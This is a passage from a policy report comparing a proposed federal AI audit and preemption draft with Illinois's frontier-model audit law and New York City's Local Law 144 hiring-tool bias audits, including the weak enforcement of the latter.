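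The federal audit would mostly be stronger than the one in Illinois. It would check design adequacy as well as compliance, which would address Scott Wisor's criticism of the Illinois audit. An auditor would have to alert the US attorney general within seven days if it found that a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties may be weaker than the states', partly because the state laws allow $3 million for later violations. But if a developer violated its framework for 60 days, the federal limit would be $60 million, while an Illinois court might count only one violation.

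The public would lose the individual audit reports, and states much of their authority. For three years, no state could keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act most. The draft would suspend the kind of rule an Illinois auditor enforces when checking whether staff tested a model before release. States could still regulate what happens after deployment, so a duty to report incidents with released models might survive. Internal use is harder to classify, because the draft defines deployment as making a model available "for use" without saying by whom.

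The timing also favours developers. The ban on state laws would begin on the day of enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. In the meantime, they might face neither a state nor a federal audit. The audit duty and the ban would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the draft became law in July 2027, the suspended parts of the Illinois audit could not begin before July 2030, and the federal audits might run for only about two years.

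Injured people could still sue developers under state common law, which the draft expressly preserves, but they would no longer have a published audit report to start from.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, argues that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would hold back American companies and do little for consumers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Only Illinois requires frontier audits so far, so there is no patchwork of audit laws yet. Her argument would be stronger if California passed AB 1 and SB 27. SB 27 would require developers to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and other work.

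As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft, according to Newsweek. A new Congress begins on January 3. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the ban on state laws had already brought Trahan significant pushback. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee or through the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but that moratorium was much broader, so the vote is only weak evidence about this draft.

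### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest-running audit requirement written specifically for AI. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

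The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish this result and keep using the tool. But rejected applicants could cite the figure in a discrimination case, which gives an employer a reason not to publish it.

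Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits were published in the law's first six months.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many it covered. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had to publish an audit, but 9% if 200 did. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, late changes to the law narrowed its scope. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or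 overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and an outsider can't check this without watching them work. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply avoids the cost of an audit and the risk of publishing a bad ratio.

The city did little to challenge such decisions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency received two complaints in two years. When the state's auditors placed 12 test calls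 to complain about hiring tools, staff routed only three correctly. Applicants are least likely to complain when employers haven't disclosed that they use AI, and DiNapoli's statement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble spotting violations in those cases.

The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Lawyers and vendors expect more investigations. No later count of published audits is known. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still described the same duties and announced that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

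Illinois's law leaves companies less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, because its test depends on computing power and revenue rather than on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. From January 2027, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency will publish a list of those that have filed, so from 2029 anyone can check which developers on the list have published an audit. A developer could still stay off the list by claiming that its models fall just below 10^26 operations, since companies rarely publish the exact figure.

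Weak enforcement is a greater danger. An Illinois auditor will look for violations without waiting for a complaint, which New York's system largely failed to do, but someone in the attorney general's office still has to understand the audit report. New York City officials missed at least 16 problems that state auditors found at the same companies. A lawyer who can't tell a trivial gap in biological testing from a serious one might do no better, even with an audit report. The Illinois Act requires large developers to pay the emergency management agency's costs of administering it, and the agency could spend part of that money on experts who can judge such gaps.
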